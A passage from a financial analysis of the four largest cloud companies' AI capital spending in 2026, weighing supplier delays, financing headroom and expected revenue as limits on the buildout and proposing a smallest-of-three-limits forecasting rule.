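In July Microsoft expected capex of more than $50 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including new finance leases, but it spent $45.2 billion. Hood explains in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Microsoft now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027, so it lowered its plan for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, a cut about the size of the quarter's shortfall.

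Microsoft did not lack money. Its operations brought in $58 billion during the quarter, more than the $39.4 billion it paid in cash for property and equipment. It also sold $25 billion of bonds the day after announcing the lower plan.

The shortage has also lasted longer than Microsoft expected. CIO Dive reported in October 2025 that Microsoft thought it would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. A year later, Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

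Azure's revenue still grew quickly, partly because Microsoft's engineers got more work out of its existing chips and found underused processors to rent out. Late deliveries therefore reduced Microsoft's spending more directly than they reduced its sales.

The reason for the suppliers' delays is less clear. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) says that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, and that one of them, IREN, has pushed a revenue target back into 2027. Some of these companies are waiting for electricity. Parekh writes that Microsoft has pulled out of a British data centre planned by Nscale, for example, where the grid may not supply power until the 2030s. Others are waiting for money. Nebius has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned sites. A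 supplier's financing problem can therefore delay Microsoft's capacity even when Microsoft has cash to spare.

An accounting change alone can also lower a capex figure. Microsoft's July plan of $175 billion was lower than its previous figure only because the company changed how it classifies leases.

### Do shortages limit spending or raise prices?

As much as half of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could be delayed, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (2026). Parekh reports that the data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, during the year. Some regulators refuse grid connections to projects that do not supply their own power, and more than 1,000 US communities have tried to restrict AI infrastructure.

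These figures probably exaggerate the effect on the four companies. The research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible, so many of the missing projects may never have had a tenant or a lender.

The companies themselves provide better evidence of scarcity. Amazon's cloud division says it has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, Fitzgerald reports, up from $707 billion a quarter earlier if both totals count the same contracts. The increase is larger than Alphabet's capex plan for the year. A company has little reason to commit so much so far ahead if it can easily buy what it needs later.

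Yet the four companies' capex rose 84% in a year, which is hard to explain if physical limits cap spending in dollars. Moody's also expects capex at the four, Oracle and CoreWeave to rise at least 25% despite the shortages, from $800 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capex at a group of nine, which includes four Chinese companies but not CoreWeave, will rise 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. It previously expected 50%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

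Shortages limit how many chips and data centres companies can get, but they can also raise prices and so increase spending. Suppose suppliers can make ten million chips, which sell for $30,000 each, or $300 billion in total. If buyers want twelve million and the price rises to $36,000, spending grows 20% to $360 billion, but buyers still get only ten million chips. Microsoft says its capex includes higher memory and storage costs. Physical limits are therefore more useful for forecasting computing power than for forecasting capex.

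Shortages may also make the boom last longer. Estrada reports that the market strategist Ed Yardeni expects capital, power and political limits to prolong it. A company that cannot spend money this year does not have to borrow it, and slower capex growth would delay when the four reach their debt limits. The benefit disappears if a company has already paid for chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity, because it then has the debt but no customers using the chips.

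### Have any of the four run short of money?

Between January and October 2026, Amazon raised its capex plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised both ends of its range by $20 billion. Meta raised its range from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. In Fitzgerald's record of these plans, the only cut in October was Microsoft's.

The companies also kept finding money after technology shares began to fall. By 3 November, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had disclosed plans within about a week to raise more than $131 billion by borrowing and selling shares, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The total includes an $80 billion credit line that Amazon can draw on when it chooses. The credit line is nearly twice Amazon's cash shortfall over the previous year.

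Published plans are an incomplete test of what limits the buildout first. They stop at the end of 2026 and do not show which projects a company rejected because capital had become too expensive.

Financing already limits smaller companies. Parekh reports that unsecured CoreWeave bonds were trading at yields above 15% and that SB Energy, a developer that needs $174 billion to deliver on its contracts, postponed a share sale. He also reports that worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Some borrowers may have raised enough earlier in the year, and Microsoft's bond sale in October was larger than the worldwide total for September. Lenders seem to be separating strong borrowers from weak ones, which fits Moody's view that smaller cloud companies and AI developers will feel the most pressure.

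Weak finances among AI developers would eventually affect the four, because the developers are among their largest customers. OpenAI has reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Estrada. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $6.8 billion a year. Microsoft can plan around the contract, but Anthropic still needs money from revenue or investors to pay for it.

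### How missing revenue reduces the ability to borrow

The financing limit might be little more than the revenue limit measured differently. Lenders cap debt at a multiple of EBITDA, and rating agencies use EBITDA forecasts that already include hoped-for AI earnings.

The invented company from the first section shows how the two are connected. It has adjusted net debt of 72 and a downgrade threshold of 1.0x. It expects EBITDA of 120 from advertising and 40 from AI next year, and plans capex of 170. The table compares that forecast with a year in which EBITDA from AI is only 10. Tax and interest are 20 in both cases.

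| | AI earns 40 | AI earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 160 | 130 |
| Operating cash flow | 140 | 110 |
| Capex | 170 | 170 |
| New borrowing | 30 | 60 |
| Net debt at year end | 102 | 132 |
| Most net debt at 1.0x | 160 | 130 |
| Headroom | 58 | −2 |

AI earned 30 less than expected, but headroom fell by 60. The company can carry 30 less debt, and it had to borrow 30 more to finish the same data centres. If the disappointment lasts, the company keeps borrowing to fill the gap:

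**lost headroom = yearly shortfall in EBITDA × (debt limit + years of shortfall)**

After three years at 1.0x, a yearly shortfall of 30 would have removed 120 of headroom. (The formula ignores extra interest and any fall in tax.)

The same effect appears in the earlier runway calculation for the four companies, in which capex grows 25% a year and cash flow from older businesses grows 10%. The next table adds a case in which AI cash flow grows 45% a year. It again uses operating cash flow before added interest in place of EBITDA.

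| End of 2028, $ billion | AI cash flow grows 45% a year | AI cash flow stays at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 897 | 776 |
| Net debt | 613 | 787 |
| Headroom at 1.0x | 284 | −11 |

If AI revenue stalled, the companies would lose about $295 billion of headroom within two years. Of this, $121 billion would come from the lower limit and $174 billion from extra borrowing.

The objection is much weaker today than it would be by the end of 2028. Financing is a largely separate limit from AI revenue while debts are low, but it depends more on that revenue as the companies borrow. On the same inputs, the four companies would end 2026 with room to borrow about $560 billion more, and losing all their AI cash flow would reduce that by only a fifth. By the end of 2028, their older businesses would still support about three quarters of the debt they could carry at 1.0x, but the companies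 would already have used nearly all of it.

A defender of high spending could reply that expected revenue matters more than current revenue. Lenders care about what a company will earn over the life of a bond. That explains why investors have kept funding the boom even though AI sales fall far short of the revenue the data centres need, and why S&P has kept Meta's rating while projecting leverage above its threshold.

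But current revenue is some of the best evidence about future revenue, which is why OpenAI's flat sales raised the cost of insuring Oracle's debt. Expectations can also change before cash flow does. Suppose lenders had expected the invented company's AI business to earn 80 the following year and now expect 20. At 1.0x expected earnings, they would immediately lend the company 60 less, before it had lost any money.

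### What does the spending imply about expected revenue?

Capex gives a rough idea of what the companies expect. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level to justify the spending of the four companies and Oracle from 2024 to 2027.

In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. They start with the five companies' combined 2022 capex of $155 billion and assume all of it went to replacing worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies must have owned $620 billion of it.

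The model then has to explain capex of $2,452 billion over the four years, which includes the pair's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027:

- $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year.
- $1,047 billion enlarges the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion.
- $1,250 billion replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

The new stock is 2.7 times the old one, so the companies would lose money on their investment unless productivity rose by at least the same factor.

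This result depends on three strong assumptions: the last dollar invested just breaks even, investors supply as much money as companies want at a required return of 15% a year after inflation, and companies can expand immediately. The model has no financing limit and no shortage of chips or power, so it cannot show whether either one limits the buildout. If shortages kept the companies from spending as much as they wanted, the companies must have expected a productivity gain larger than 2.7-fold.

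Under the same assumptions, the additional $1,047 billion of equipment has to bring in about $420 billion a year to cover wear of 25% and a return of 15%. The four companies' AI cash flow is about $110 billion. If it grew 45% a year, it would take until 2030 to reach that level. Some of the return may appear in advertising instead, especially at Meta.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as the builders of fibre networks were in the late 1990s. Competition could also lead to too much investment, because each company may be building for a market share that they cannot all win. To test this, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain is still large, at 2.0-fold for Amazon, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter also note that cautious managers might invest too little, which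 would make the estimate too low.

In this model, spending could fall even if the companies turn out to be right. If productivity doesn't jump again after the first increase, they will eventually need only to replace worn-out equipment. Their capex would then drop to $441 billion a year by 2031, about 40% of the 2027 estimate, without any lender refusing to fund them.

### A rule for forecasters

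A forecaster can combine the three limits by taking the smallest:

**spending = the smallest of what a company wants to spend, what it can finance and what suppliers can deliver**

The rule works best for one company at a time. Suppose one company wants to spend 200 and can finance 300, while another wants to spend 250 and can finance 150. Because the second company cannot use the first one's credit, they will spend only 350 in total, even though their combined financing capacity equals the 450 they want to spend.

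The next table compares Wachter and Wachter's estimates of each company's 2027 capex with the most it could spend that year before its leverage passed 1.0x. The limits use the same inputs as the runway calculation, with cash flow from older businesses growing 10%. The low end of each range is based on flat AI cash flow, and the high end on 45% growth.

| 2027, $ billion | Estimated capex | Most it could spend at 1.0x |
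|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 285 | 260–300 |
| Alphabet | 255 | 480–510 |
| Meta | 195 | 235, or 330 after its planned share sale |
| Microsoft | 250 | 305–335 |
| All four, before Meta's share sale | 985 | 1,280–1,380 |

Of the four companies, only Amazon has estimated capex in the range where its credit rating could limit spending. Its rating threshold may be as high as 1.5x, which would give it considerably more room. S&P expects Meta to spend more than $225 billion, so Meta would be close to its limit without the share sale. Wachter and Wachter's June estimates for Amazon and Alphabet are probably low, because both companies have since raised their 2026 plans.

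To spend $985 billion and keep paying dividends, the four companies would need about $275 billion to $325 billion from reserves and investors. In 2026 they sold about $229 billion of bonds through October, and Alphabet and Meta announced share sales of $182 billion. Investors could probably supply the money again.

Suppliers' capacity is harder to estimate. If the four companies' capex grew by 25%, the minimum implied by Moody's forecast, it would reach about $910 billion, less than the $985 billion in the table. If it grew by TrendForce's 60%, it would reach about $1.17 trillion. Neither forecast measures physical supply alone, but together they suggest that late deliveries could hold back Alphabet and Microsoft in 2027 well before their credit ratings do.

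As results arrive, a forecaster can check which limit applies.

| Limit | Evidence that it applies | The four companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they want to spend | idle data centres, falling rental prices for chips, cancelled orders | demand exceeded supply at Microsoft, and rental prices rose |
| What they can finance | cuts while customers are waiting and suppliers can deliver, failed bond or share sales | no such cut in their published plans, and large bond sales succeeded |
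| What suppliers can deliver | spending below plan with cash left over, late deliveries, rising equipment prices | Microsoft missed its capex forecast because of late deliveries |

A forecaster should re-estimate the financing, revenue and physical supply limits whenever expected AI revenue changes. Lower expectations reduce how much companies want to spend and how much lenders will provide, so spending could fall quickly even if physical supply had been the tightest limit until then. Cheaper chips and shorter queues for power would then reflect weaker demand rather than greater supply.
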